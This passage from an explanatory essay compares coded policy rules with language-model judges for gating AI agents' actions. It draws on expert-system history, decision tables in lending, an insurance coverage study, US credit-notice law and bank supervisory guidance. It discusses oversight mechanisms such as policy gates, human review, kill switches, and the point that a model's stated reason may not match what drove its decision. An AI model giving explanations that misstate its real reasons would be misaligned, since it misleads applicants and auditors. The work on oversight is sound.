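Drafting also reveals questions that the policy leaves open. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 159 calls against the clauses in their hand-written rules, and it disagreed with those rules on 77. In 30 of these, Claude got a fact wrong. For example, it refused some cabin changes because passengers might already have flown, although every flight was still in the future. Another 43 disagreements were about interpretation, such as whether one "yes" covers several changes. As with the start of the 90 days, a policy's owner can settle that question before the gate goes live.

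The reply assumes that the review happens and that it works. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of developers said they always check AI-generated code before it ships. The hand-written basic-economy rule also shows that careful people can make the same mistake as the model, so reading the rules is a weak review by itself. It helps to look at real requests that each rule would have refused, because a fault in code repeats and tends to show up in a small sample. A judge's errors are scattered, so they are harder to find this way.

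Reviewing a draft can't fix a coded version of the goodwill clause. A translator can also drop a clause without telling anyone, and the compiled airline and shop rules both had such gaps. Reading the code alone won't reveal these omissions, so the reviewer has to go through the policy sentence by sentence and identify the rule that enforces each one. A judge or a clerk has to handle any sentence that has no rule.

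## What expert systems showed about the cost of upkeep

A reviewer who matches every sentence of a policy with a rule has checked only one version of that policy. If the shop later changes its courier or starts selling furniture, somebody has to update the rules without breaking the ones that still work. Few companies have done this for long with AI agents. AWS's AgentCore Policy has been generally available only since March 2026, and the studies of coded gates by Kang, Zhang, Yu and their colleagues all tested newly written rules. Expert systems, which companies built in the 1980s, provide a longer record.

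An expert system was a program that gave advice or made decisions in one narrow subject, using if-then rules that engineers wrote after talking to specialists. A separate, general-purpose inference program worked out which rules applied. By the middle of the decade, industry was using several hundred of these systems, according to *Expert Systems*, a display text from the Computer History Museum. Keeping the rules separate was supposed to make upkeep easy, because an engineer could change a rule without changing the inference program.

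### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

The best-known expert system in business was R1, later renamed XCON, which configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were one of a kind. Somebody had to add any missing parts to each order and work out where about 90 components should go. DEC had already failed to automate the job with ordinary programming.

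John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built R1 and described its early history in *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981). R1 kept a list of facts about the order and the partly finished configuration. On each cycle, the inference program compared every rule with those facts and applied one that matched. This changed the facts, so other rules might apply on the next cycle. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

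| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype that could configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Added rules for special situations |
| June 1980 | 500 | Complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | New features and corrections |
| 1986 | About 3,500 | Covered more families of computer |
| 1987 | 6,200 | DEC was writing a successor |

The 1986 figure comes from *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), and the 1987 figure comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). The jump looks too large for one year, so the two counts may not cover the same things.

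Six specialists tested R1 on 50 orders in late 1979. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and concluded that DEC should start using it. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly two-fifths of the reports came from wrong or missing rules, and the rest from bad component data, bad input or a misunderstanding by the person reporting. McDermott concluded that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders by the end of the test. The airline part of τ²-bench also has 50 tasks, so a gate that does well on it could still have many undiscovered faults.

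DEC set up a group of 12 people to run R1. Five of them maintained and extended the rules, and each needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. By 1986, the work had taken more than 50 person-years.

XCON probably still saved more than it cost. According to Bobrow and colleagues, it configured over 97% of orders for DEC's VAX-11 computers, and its upkeep was expensive but well worth the money. Lecture notes from Middlesex University, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, put the savings at $25 million a year. Even at $200,000 per person-year, the whole effort would have cost $10 million.

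But XCON was getting harder to change. Soloway and colleagues report that about half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. They rated its performance satisfactory, but DEC still developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it to make upkeep easier. Wright (1993), who describes a later configuration system, says the most serious drawback of DEC's approach was the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid.

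New products explain only part of this work. DEC added about 2,500 rules to the original system. Bobrow and colleagues attribute about 35% of them to new types of computer and 15% to new tasks, such as laying out cables. The other half refined how the system did its existing job. In *Knowledge maintenance*, a survey of the field, Menzies (1999) says that a set of rules may never stop changing, even when its subject is stable, and cites one project in which there was "always one further important addition".

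### Easy to add, hard to understand

Adding rules to R1 was easy at first. In late 1980, McDermott and colleagues added about 100 rules to handle customers' special requirements, with almost no change to the existing rules. The new rules ran when a requirement became relevant and changed the list of facts, and then the old rules continued. But a maintainer who later read only the old rules could not have seen why the facts had changed.

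Exceptions could be just as hard to see. When two rules applied and one matched everything the other did and more, R1's inference program chose the more specific one. Suppose the refund shop used this method. Its general rule is to refuse refunds after 90 days, and an engineer adds a rule that allows a late refund if the manufacturer has recalled the product. The new rule takes effect without any edit to the old one, so somebody who reads only the 90-day rule cannot tell that it has an exception. After a few years, the recall rule might have its own exception for products the customer has modified, and that exception might have another for modifications the shop sold.

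McDermott wrote that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to produce a "convoluted" set of rules that is harder for people to understand. The 1980 rewrite of R1 took four person-months and removed a third of the rules, although the new version could do more. The team removed about 150 rules because they were redundant, because one general rule could replace several, or because the team found a simpler method. McDermott expected R1 to need at least one more rewrite.

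Rules also gave poor results just outside the situations that the people who wrote them had in mind. R1 originally placed a computer's cabinets in a straight line, as if the room had unlimited length, so it couldn't work out the length of some cables. Bobrow and colleagues note that such systems often contain no statement of where their knowledge stops applying.

### The reasons missing from MYCIN's rules

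MYCIN was an expert system that diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. William Clancey, who worked on it, tried to use its rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, he reports that the rules left out much of what a student needed.

One rule in MYCIN was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. The rules didn't include this reason, which matters for upkeep as well as for teaching. Suppose a child has a deadly infection that only tetracycline can treat. A maintainer who knows the rule protects teeth can see that it needs an exception, but one who has only the rule might think the drug would kill the child. Asking a doctor may not help, because Clancey found that doctors often couldn't explain rules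 they followed and believed.

The order of a rule's conditions could also matter, even when nobody had recorded why. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) gives the example of a rule that checks a patient's age before checking for alcoholism, which can keep the program from asking whether a small child drinks too much. A maintainer who reordered the conditions could lose this protection without deleting any of them. The order of the rules themselves had no such purpose, since MYCIN tried the rules for a question in the order people had entered them.

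MYCIN's rules gave each conclusion a certainty score. Clancey says this score usually combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment. So if new research showed that a disease was rarer than doctors had thought, a maintainer wouldn't know how much to lower the score.

Looking back ten years later, Clancey no longer thought of a rule's reason as permanent proof that the rule is correct. He recommended recording what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it. In the refund shop, such a record could be a comment above the rule:

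```
// (b) No refund after 90 days from delivery
// Purpose: stop customers returning worn-out goods
// Previously counted from purchase; slow parcels used up the window
```

An engineer who later handles a recalled heater can tell from the second line that an exception would be reasonable. The third line should keep anyone from "simplifying" the rule back to the purchase date.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

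XCON's and MYCIN's rules came from specialists' knowledge, but a company's policy is already written down, so a closer comparison is a program that researchers at Imperial College London based on a statute. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into about 500 rules in two months, without expert legal help. The researchers suggested that an airline could use the same method for its rules on refunding tickets.

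Each rule had one conclusion and a list of conditions. For example, a person becomes a citizen at birth if the birth was in the UK, it was on or after the day the Act came into force, and a parent was a citizen or settled in the UK. Other rules defined "parent" and "settled". To answer a question, the program worked backwards from the conclusion and asked the user for any fact it couldn't derive.

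The Act also contains vague terms, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The researchers' simplest method was to assume such a condition was met and include it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". They handled some official discretion similarly, by adding a condition that the minister had decided to use it.

The program handled exceptions by assuming that anything it couldn't prove was false. This usually worked, but it could reverse the law for abandoned babies. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK has a qualifying parent unless somebody shows otherwise. If nobody knows who the parents are, a program can't prove that either one qualifies, so it would conclude that neither does, treat the presumption as disproved, and deny the baby citizenship. Sergot and colleagues noticed this and rewrote the rule. The Rego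 mistake of allowing any refund that is `not too_late` has the same cause.

Sadri kept changing the rules even though the text of the Act stayed the same. Early rules used the relation "x is a parent of y". Under a later section, a child born outside marriage becomes legitimate if the parents marry, and the man counts as the father only from then on. Whether someone is a parent therefore depends on the date, so every rule that mentioned parents had to include one. Once there were hundreds of rules, Sergot and colleagues found that the difficulty of a change was "largely a matter of luck", because it depended on whether they had chosen convenient terms at the start. The refund shop would face the same problem if it began sending orders in several parcels, because each item would then have its own delivery date.

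A later profile by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, highlights the program's assumptions that a statement is false if the program can't prove it and that a user can settle the vague terms. The second assumption makes the achievement less impressive, since a lawyer would spend much of a disputed case arguing about those terms. Sergot and colleagues acknowledged this and said they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning. A company coding its own policy needs to decide who will judge vague terms such as "good character", because if the AI agent does, the coded rule only records the agent's opinion.

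### How far the comparison with policy engines holds

Most sets of rules for agents are much smaller than XCON's. The gate that Yu and colleagues compiled for an airline has 10 rules, and Sondera's researchers started from an 88-rule medical policy. Agent rules also do a simpler job. XCON had to build a configuration in about 1,000 steps, each of which could change what happened next, while a policy engine checks whether a single call is allowed.

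Cedar avoids two of the worst problems, because its policies can't change data and their order doesn't matter. Exceptions are also easier to see. A `forbid` overrides any `permit`, so the engineer has to write the recall exception into the 90-day rule itself, where anyone reading the rule will find it. This takes more work than adding a separate rule. Rego is closer to the old systems, because its rules can use one another's results.

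The maintainers of R1, also called XCON, learned about many faults from forms that factory staff filled in. Half of the rules changed each year, so the team would probably have found Cedar's comparison of old and new rules very useful.

Rules can still interact through facts they share. If an engineer changes the interceptor to count days from dispatch instead of delivery, the meaning of every rule that uses that number changes, even though the Cedar text stays the same. Much of the complexity that made XCON hard to maintain may therefore move into the code that gathers facts.

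Language models make rewriting much cheaper. R1's rewrite took four person-months, while compiling the airline policy cost Yu and colleagues about a dollar. A company could regenerate its rules whenever the policy changed instead of patching them for years. However, each new translation can introduce faults, as happened when Zhang and colleagues had a model translate the airline policy again. The company would have to review the rules each time, and it would lose any correction made in the code that wasn't also in the written policy or a test case.

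Models can't recover a reason nobody wrote down, either. A model asked to explain the 90-day limit would give a plausible reason, but it might not be the shop's.

Upkeep costs will depend mostly on how often the business changes. A refund policy may need a few edits a year, but a company that gives hundreds of agents access to new tools every month could change at a rate closer to DEC's.

### Prose policies also accumulate exceptions

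Leaving the policy in prose avoids the work of updating code, but the policy still gets more complicated. The nationality program needed a date for parenthood because the Act changes the meaning of "father" dozens of sections after first using the word. Coding the Act also exposed a gap that was already in the statute. If an abandoned baby's parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the grounds for the baby's citizenship disappear, and Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this case.

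Company policies have the same faults. The airline policy, for example, has conflicting sentences about changes to basic economy bookings. If somebody adds a sentence to a prompt after every bad conversation, the prompt will probably end up with more of these conflicts, because adding a sentence is even easier than adding a rule to R1.

Hidden ordering is a problem in prose too. In the *LPG* experiments, shuffling a policy's rules could change a model's verdicts, so an owner who moves a paragraph to make the document easier to read could change who gets a refund. A new sentence about furniture might also affect decisions on coffee grinders, because the model reads the whole text each time. In Cedar, a new rule that applies only to furniture can't affect decisions on grinders.

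Bottaci (1985) examined the claim that rules are convenient to modify and concluded that they are no easier or harder to extend than other ways of representing knowledge. Ease of extension depends on how suitably the material is organized. This suggests that a well-organized prose policy could be easier to maintain than a messy set of coded rules.

Prose policies can also be checked, but with weaker tools. A model can read a policy and list apparent contradictions, but it can't offer the kind of proof that Cedar's analysis does. The most useful check is to rerun the shop's decided cases whenever the policy or the judge's model changes. Menzies describes similar libraries of desired behavior for expert systems. The shop's library would include Ana's broken grinder, Ben's complaint about the sale price and the recalled heater.

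## Decision tables and rules engines in lending and insurance

Lenders and insurers kept coding their policies after the expert systems of the 1980s went out of fashion. Barr (2025), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, recalled in a speech that another governor had discussed AI in consumer lending as early as 1997. Today lenders and insurers often keep their policies in a business rules engine, software that stores rules separately from the rest of an application, lets staff edit and test them, and runs them on each case. It works much like a policy engine but can return any outcome the firm defines, such as an interest rate or a referral to an underwriter (an employee who judges applications).

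Staff often write the rules as decision tables. Each row is a rule, with one column for each input and another for the outcome. The Object Management Group, an industry consortium, publishes a standard for these tables called Decision Model and Notation (DMN). With DMN, an analyst can read the same table that the software runs, and a firm can move its tables between products.

### A loan table with an overlap and a gap

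Suppose a lender calculates its own credit score and also looks at how much of an applicant's monthly income goes on debt payments.

| Row | Credit score | Debt payments as a share of income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 600 | Any | Decline |
| 2 | 600 to 700 | 45% or less | Refer to an underwriter |
| 3 | 700 or more | 40% or less | Approve |
| 4 | 600 or more | More than 45% | Decline |

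The table has two faults that are easy to miss. An applicant with a score of 700 and debt payments of 35% matches both row 2 and row 3, and one with a score of 720 and debt payments of 43% matches no row.

A completeness check finds both faults by dividing each input at every boundary in the table. That gives four ranges of scores and three ranges of debt payments, or 12 combinations. Everyone within a combination matches the same rows, so 12 tests cover every possible applicant:

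| Credit score | 40% or less | More than 40%, up to 45% | More than 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 600 | Row 1 | Row 1 | Row 1 |
| 600 to 699 | Row 2 | Row 2 | Row 4 |
| Exactly 700 | **Rows 2 and 3** | Row 2 | Row 4 |
| Above 700 | Row 3 | **None** | Row 4 |

What happens to the applicant with a score of 700 depends on the table's hit policy, a DMN setting for cases where several rows match:

- **Unique** allows only one matching row, so the overlap is an error.
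- **Any** allows several matches if they have the same outcome. Here they don't, so this is also an error.
- **First** uses the matching row nearest the top, so the lender refers the applicant. If somebody swapped rows 2 and 3, the lender would approve the same applicant.
- **Priority** uses whichever outcome the lender has ranked higher.
- **Collect** returns every match, in this case both "refer" and "approve". This is more useful for a table that lists the documents missing from an application.

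Unique is the default, and probably the best choice while a table is new, because it exposes the mistake that First would hide.

None of the hit policies fills the gap, so the applicant with a score of 720 gets no result unless the lender sets a default. Cedar would deny the request. That default is sensible for an agent's refund, but here the lender would be rejecting someone without any rule requiring it. The table refers people with the same debts and lower scores, so the gap is probably a mistake, but someone who knows the policy has to decide.

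### Scores and rules together

A credit score is a statistical estimate of risk, based on how earlier loans turned out. It combines many factors, so a long record of on-time payments can make up for a short time in a job. Letting one factor offset another isn't suitable for a legal bar such as a minimum age. A 17-year-old with a steady income might have a low estimated risk, but a lender that can't enforce a contract against a minor will still want to refuse the loan.

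Lenders therefore put rules around the score. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on US credit notices from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes several such arrangements. Some lenders automatically deny applicants who are minors or have declared bankruptcy. Some approve or deny on the score alone, and some send a "gray band" of middling scores to a person, as row 2 does.

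As with a classifier, a new version of the scoring model can change who gets a loan even if the rules stay the same, so the lender may have to reset the thresholds.

### Where a language model can enter

For example, an applicant with a score of 650 might earn $5,000 a month before tax and pay $2,100 a month towards debts. The debt payments are 42% of income, so under row 2 the application goes to an underwriter. A language model could help at four points.

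An AI agent could read the applicant's payslip and fill in the income field. If it enters the take-home pay of $4,200 by mistake, debt payments become 50% of income and row 4 declines the loan. Storing each figure with the line of the document it came from lets a clerk or the applicant check it.

A model could also draft the table from the written policy. The completeness check would find overlaps and gaps in the draft, but not rows that misstate the policy.

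If a language model only explains the result, it doesn't affect the decision, but it may give the applicant a wrong explanation. The lender can reduce this risk by giving the model the decision-table row that applied and asking it only to reword the reason.

The largest change comes when the model makes the decision. It could consider a letter showing that one of the applicant's debts ends next month, which the table has no column for. But there are no rows to check for gaps, two identical applications may get different outcomes, and the model also has to provide the reason for the decision.

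### A test on insurance coverage

Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026), in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, compared rules that a model had drafted with models that decided each case. The question was whether a US health plan covers a given medical procedure. One of the researchers works at Optum AI, part of a large health-services company, and the study used internal plan documents. The system works like this:

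1. A small model, the retriever, finds the passages in a plan that determine coverage. This is harder than finding passages on the same topic. The rule for an insulin pump, for example, may be in a paragraph about medical equipment and not in the section on diabetes.
2. GPT-4.1 describes each procedure with yes-or-no attributes, such as `is_surgical`. It does this once per procedure, and the attributes can be reused for other plans.
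3. GPT-4.1 turns the passages into rules that use those attributes.
4. A rules engine applies the rules, with no further calls to a language model, and shows a human reviewer which rule matched and why. The reviewer makes the decision.

To train the retriever, about 20 certified specialists marked the decisive passages in 172 plan documents. The researchers then tested the system on 814 procedures under each of seven other plans, using earlier human decisions as the correct answers.

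| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Reported running cost for 11,000 procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.87 | 0.93 | $22 |
| GPT-4.1 reading the whole plan | 0.82 | 0.89 | $38,720 |
| GPT-4.1 reading the retrieved passages | 0.92 | 0.95 | $9,680 |
| GPT-5-mini reading the retrieved passages | 0.94 | 0.96 | $4,840 |

The paper's summary reports a 44% saving and a 4.5% improvement in F1, but these figures come from different comparisons. The F1 improvement is over GPT-4.1 reading the whole plan. The saving matches a comparison with GPT-5-mini, which was more accurate than the rules. The models did better when given the same passages as the rule writer, and GPT-5-mini then made fewer than half as many errors as the rules.

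The reported saving is doubtful. The paper includes the $2,680 cost of training the retriever in the total for the rules but not in the total for GPT-5-mini, which used the same retriever. Correcting this would make the rules look even cheaper. But the paper's running costs for the models seem far too high. At the price it gives for GPT-5-mini, the reported 44 cents per procedure would buy about 1.8 million tokens of input. The retriever passes on at most ten passages, each short enough to fit within its 1,536-token limit, so reading them should cost less than half a cent. Even with some output, GPT-5-mini would probably cost nearer $100 than $4,840 for 11,000 procedures under one plan. Neither total includes the specialists' pay.

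The accuracy figures also need a baseline. If 87% of the procedures were covered, a program that always answered "covered" would match the rules' accuracy and F1. The paper doesn't report what share of the procedures were covered.

In 73.5% of the rules' errors, a rule matched but lacked the right attribute, often one that came late in a long list. In the other 26.5%, no rule matched, which is the same fault as the gap in the loan table. GPT-4.1's prompt required that no procedure match more than one rule, in effect a Unique hit policy, and prohibited a fallback rule. A person who corrected the draft could probably fix some of these errors. The results are therefore weak evidence about carefully reviewed rules, but they suggest that an insurer shouldn't expect a model's first draft to be more accurate than the model's own reading of the right passage.

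### The reasons owed to a rejected applicant

US lenders also have to consider how they will explain rejections. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply whether a person, a table or a model made the decision. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and to give a rejected consumer either the specific reasons or notice of the right to request them.

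The reasons a lender gives must be the main ones for its decision. Under the regulation, citing the lender's "internal standards or policies" or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. An AI agent that tells an applicant only that the loan "doesn't meet our lending policy" hasn't given an adequate reason.

The CFPB commentary also requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

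In the loan table, row 4 supplies a usable reason because debt payments relative to income are a specific factor. Row 1 doesn't, because "score below 600" isn't specific enough under the regulation, so the lender has to identify which factors lowered the score. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who just passed. If an applicant got 30 points for payment history where those people averaged 70, and 20 for length of residence where they averaged 25, payment history should be the first reason listed.

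If row 2 refers an application and the underwriter then declines it, the reasons have to come from both the score and the underwriter's review.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB's past guidance on AI includes an archived post, *Innovation spotlight*, which states that lenders may not use technology if they can't give accurate reasons for their decisions. In a circular on AI and complex credit models, the CFPB also said that lenders couldn't just pick reasons from its sample form if those weren't the real ones.

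The agency withdrew that circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms on May 12, 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. They were among 67 guidance documents the agency withdrew that day, and SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals aren't necessarily final. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the regulation that the guidance interpreted.

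In April 2026, the CFPB changed Regulation B. Hosie, Johnson and Yarows (2026), in *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month*, report that the new rule ends claims based on the unequal effects of a neutral practice, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and changes the provisions on special lending programs run for profit. NCLC, a consumer-law group, lists the same three changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date, and mentions a lawsuit to overturn the rule. Neither account mentions a change to the duty to give reasons, so that duty appears to remain in force.

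Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB restated the duty in a new circular on May 5, 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders, and may have confused this circular with the withdrawn 2022 one, which had a nearly identical number and covered the same subject. Either way, the duty comes from the regulation. But federal enforcement has weakened, and Morgan Lewis reports that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025.

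From January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show rejected applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The applicant whose take-home pay was entered in the income field could then spot the $4,200 and have it corrected. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

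### A reason from a row and a reason from a model

When row 4 declines an application, the engine can log the row, the score and the debt figure. The row's condition caused the decision, and anyone can confirm this by lowering the debt figure to 44% and running the table again. The outcome then changes from "decline" to "refer". For scores above 700, the table returns no result because of the gap in the table.

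Suppose instead that a language model declines an application and the lender then asks it why. The model produces an explanation that fits the application and the outcome, so it may well cite high debt, a common reason for rejection, even if something else, such as the applicant's postcode, made the difference. Asking for the reason before the decision doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is the real one either, because the decision can still depend on something the model left out.

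The lender can test the explanation by changing the factor it names. If the model still declines the application when debt payments fall from 42% to 20% of income, but approves it with a different postcode, the stated reason was probably wrong. Since the model's answers can vary, the lender would have to run each version several times. It would also have to guess which other factors to try, and some may matter only in combination. This is much more work than reading a log, and the lender would have to do it for every rejection to be confident in each notice.

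The law lets people make credit decisions even though they also give reasons after the fact that aren't the real ones. But the commentary requires a person's reasons to relate to the factors that the person "actually reviewed". A model normally receives the whole application, so a list of what it received doesn't show which factors affected its decision.

The matching row can also omit a reason for rejection. An applicant with a score of 580 and debt payments of 55% matches only row 1. The notice would list the factors behind the low score, and the applicant might spend a year improving it and then be declined under row 4. The lender can avoid this by using a separate table of rejection reasons, with the Collect hit policy, to record every limit the applicant failed.

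## What bank supervisors and auditors ask for

Government examiners and a bank's own auditors want to know whether the method behind thousands of decisions is sound, and whether anyone would notice if it stopped working. For statistical models such as credit scores, banks answer those questions through model risk management.

The bank keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail for a reader to understand the risks of each. Before the bank relies on a new credit score, someone validates it by examining its design, assumptions and data, and testing it on loans the developers didn't use. Staff then monitor the score, because a model built on one kind of customer may do worse when the bank starts lending to another. The bank also needs what supervisors call effective challenge, which is criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough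 to get the model changed.

Much of this would also apply to a model judge. Its entry in the bank's inventory could list the model version, the prompt, the policy text and the decisions it affects. Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what later happened, is a poor fit for a model judge. A bank can check its credit scores within a few years by seeing which borrowers stopped paying, but a verdict that a refund complies with the policy isn't a prediction, so no later event can prove it wrong. The bank can only compare the verdict with the opinion of a person who has read the same policy, and two careful people may disagree about a word like "unfairly".

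### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out this practice in April 2011 in joint guidance that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The guidance detailed how validators should report to management, how banks should pay them and what internal auditors should do, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Orrick. Banks spent heavily to comply, and small banks in particular applied the guidance more rigidly than the agencies had intended.

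On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets; Orrick gives the old threshold as $1 billion. Validators no longer need to work in a separate part of the organization if their review is rigorous. The agencies promise not to criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

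SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to produce numerical estimates. Coded rules fall outside the guidance because the definition excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind their design or use. These rules contain no statistical estimate that could be wrong. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore model judges, for now because the agencies consider the technology "novel and rapidly evolving".

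The boundary is less tidy inside a real lending system:

| Part of the system | Does SR 26-2 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Yes | It is a statistical estimate of risk |
| Rule declining debt payments above 45% of income | Usually not | It is a fixed rule, though the bank may have chosen 45% from a statistical study |
| Small trained classifier that scores messages for health data | Probably | It is AI, but neither generative nor agentic |
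| Language model that labels messages or judges actions | Probably not | It is generative AI |
| Agent that fills in loan applications | No | It is agentic AI |

The guidance could be read to include or exclude the 45% limit. If the bank chose the limit by studying past defaults, the rule's design does rest on a statistical theory. If a bank replaced the classifier with a language model that gave the same label, the guidance would probably no longer cover that label, although the decision would be no safer.

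### The duties that remain

The agencies can still act against a bank for breaking the law, or for "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly. A lender that uses a model judge must still give rejected applicants specific reasons. For tools outside SR 26-2, the agencies leave the choice of controls to the bank's own risk management. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to deal with many AI concerns on their own, especially those about agents.

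The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, said the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches (ways to shut a system down) during routine examinations. A bank with an agent in production therefore needs answers to these questions, even though no model guidance covers the agent.

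### The Comptroller's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a set of considerations for examiners to use in such inspections. The OCC applies the term "super intelligence," which comes from a recent executive order, to the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities." In practice the term means AI, not AI that surpasses people. According to a footnote, the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already covers the others.

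The framework creates no new requirements. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But it shows what examiners may consider, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, so banks will probably read it closely.

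One consideration is permitted use. Before deploying an agent, and again after any material change, a bank may document:

- what the agent is and isn't for
- who or what may call it
- which data and systems it may reach
- which actions it may take
- when a person has to review its work or suspend it

For a loan agent, the document might permit it to read payslips and fill in applications but not to approve anything. A set of Cedar rules already states much of this in a form that the gateway enforces. If the bank uses a model judge instead, the examiner needs separate evidence that the judge follows the written policy.

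The bank's risk rating for each use may depend on the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank delegates, and how closely people supervise. Technical sophistication does not decide the rating. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. A bank therefore can't expect a low rating just because coded rules make the decision. Other factors include whether the bank can reverse and explain the action, so a small refund that a shop could reclaim would rank well below a refused mortgage. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, and higher-consequence uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy and more independent validation.

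The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person approves an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to step in. Many dashboards would not give a person that practical ability. For example, a clerk watching an agent issue hundreds of refunds an hour can stop the agent but is unlikely to stop any particular bad refund.

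Testing should depend on how important the use is. Morrison Foerster adds that banks may adapt their model-risk practices to systems whose answers vary between runs and to vendors' models that keep changing. Monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A judge that is right 99% of the time could still fail that standard if its errors include disclosing customers' accounts.

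Documentation and auditability are a separate component, which the OCC groups with testing, vendor risk and internal audit under "assurance". Assurance here means evidence that the controls continue to work, so a description of the controls as first installed wouldn't be enough.

### State and Canadian supervisors

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them far below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published a guide in September 2026 with questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. Even a small bank with one customer-service agent could therefore face questions about it.

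*Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. That timing matches Guideline E-23, which the federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, will bring into effect on May 1, 2027. E-23 counts AI and machine-learning methods as models, so a Canadian bank would probably have to treat a model judge as a model. SR 26-2 gives a US bank no reason to do so.

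### One declined loan, two audit records

An auditor's work is quite different under the two approaches. Suppose the loan applicant earns $5,000 a month before tax, and the case should go to an underwriter. The lender uses the applicant's take-home pay of $4,200 instead, which raises debt payments from 42% to 50% of income, and declines the loan. The applicant complains six months later.

In one version of the story, an agent typed the wrong income and a rules engine applied the decision table. In the other, a model judge read the written policy and the payslip, and picked the wrong figure itself. With good logging, the auditor could retrieve the following:

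| Auditor's question | Rules engine | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy applied? | The version of the table in force that day | The policy text and the rest of the prompt |
| What made the decision? | The engine's software version | The model version that answered |
| What information did it have? | Score 650, income $4,200, debts $2,100 | The whole application, including both income figures |
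| What was the result? | Decline | Decline |
| What reason is on record? | Row 4: debt payments above 45% of income | A paragraph that cites high debts |
| What does a rerun give? | Decline, every time | Probably decline, possibly a referral |
| What if the income were $5,000? | Referral, every time | An answer that takes several runs to establish |

The exact replay correctly confirms that an applicant with an income of $4,200 should be declined, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. To find it, the auditor has to compare the income field with the payslip, which is possible only if the lender kept the payslip. The judge's record may be more helpful here because the prompt includes the payslip.

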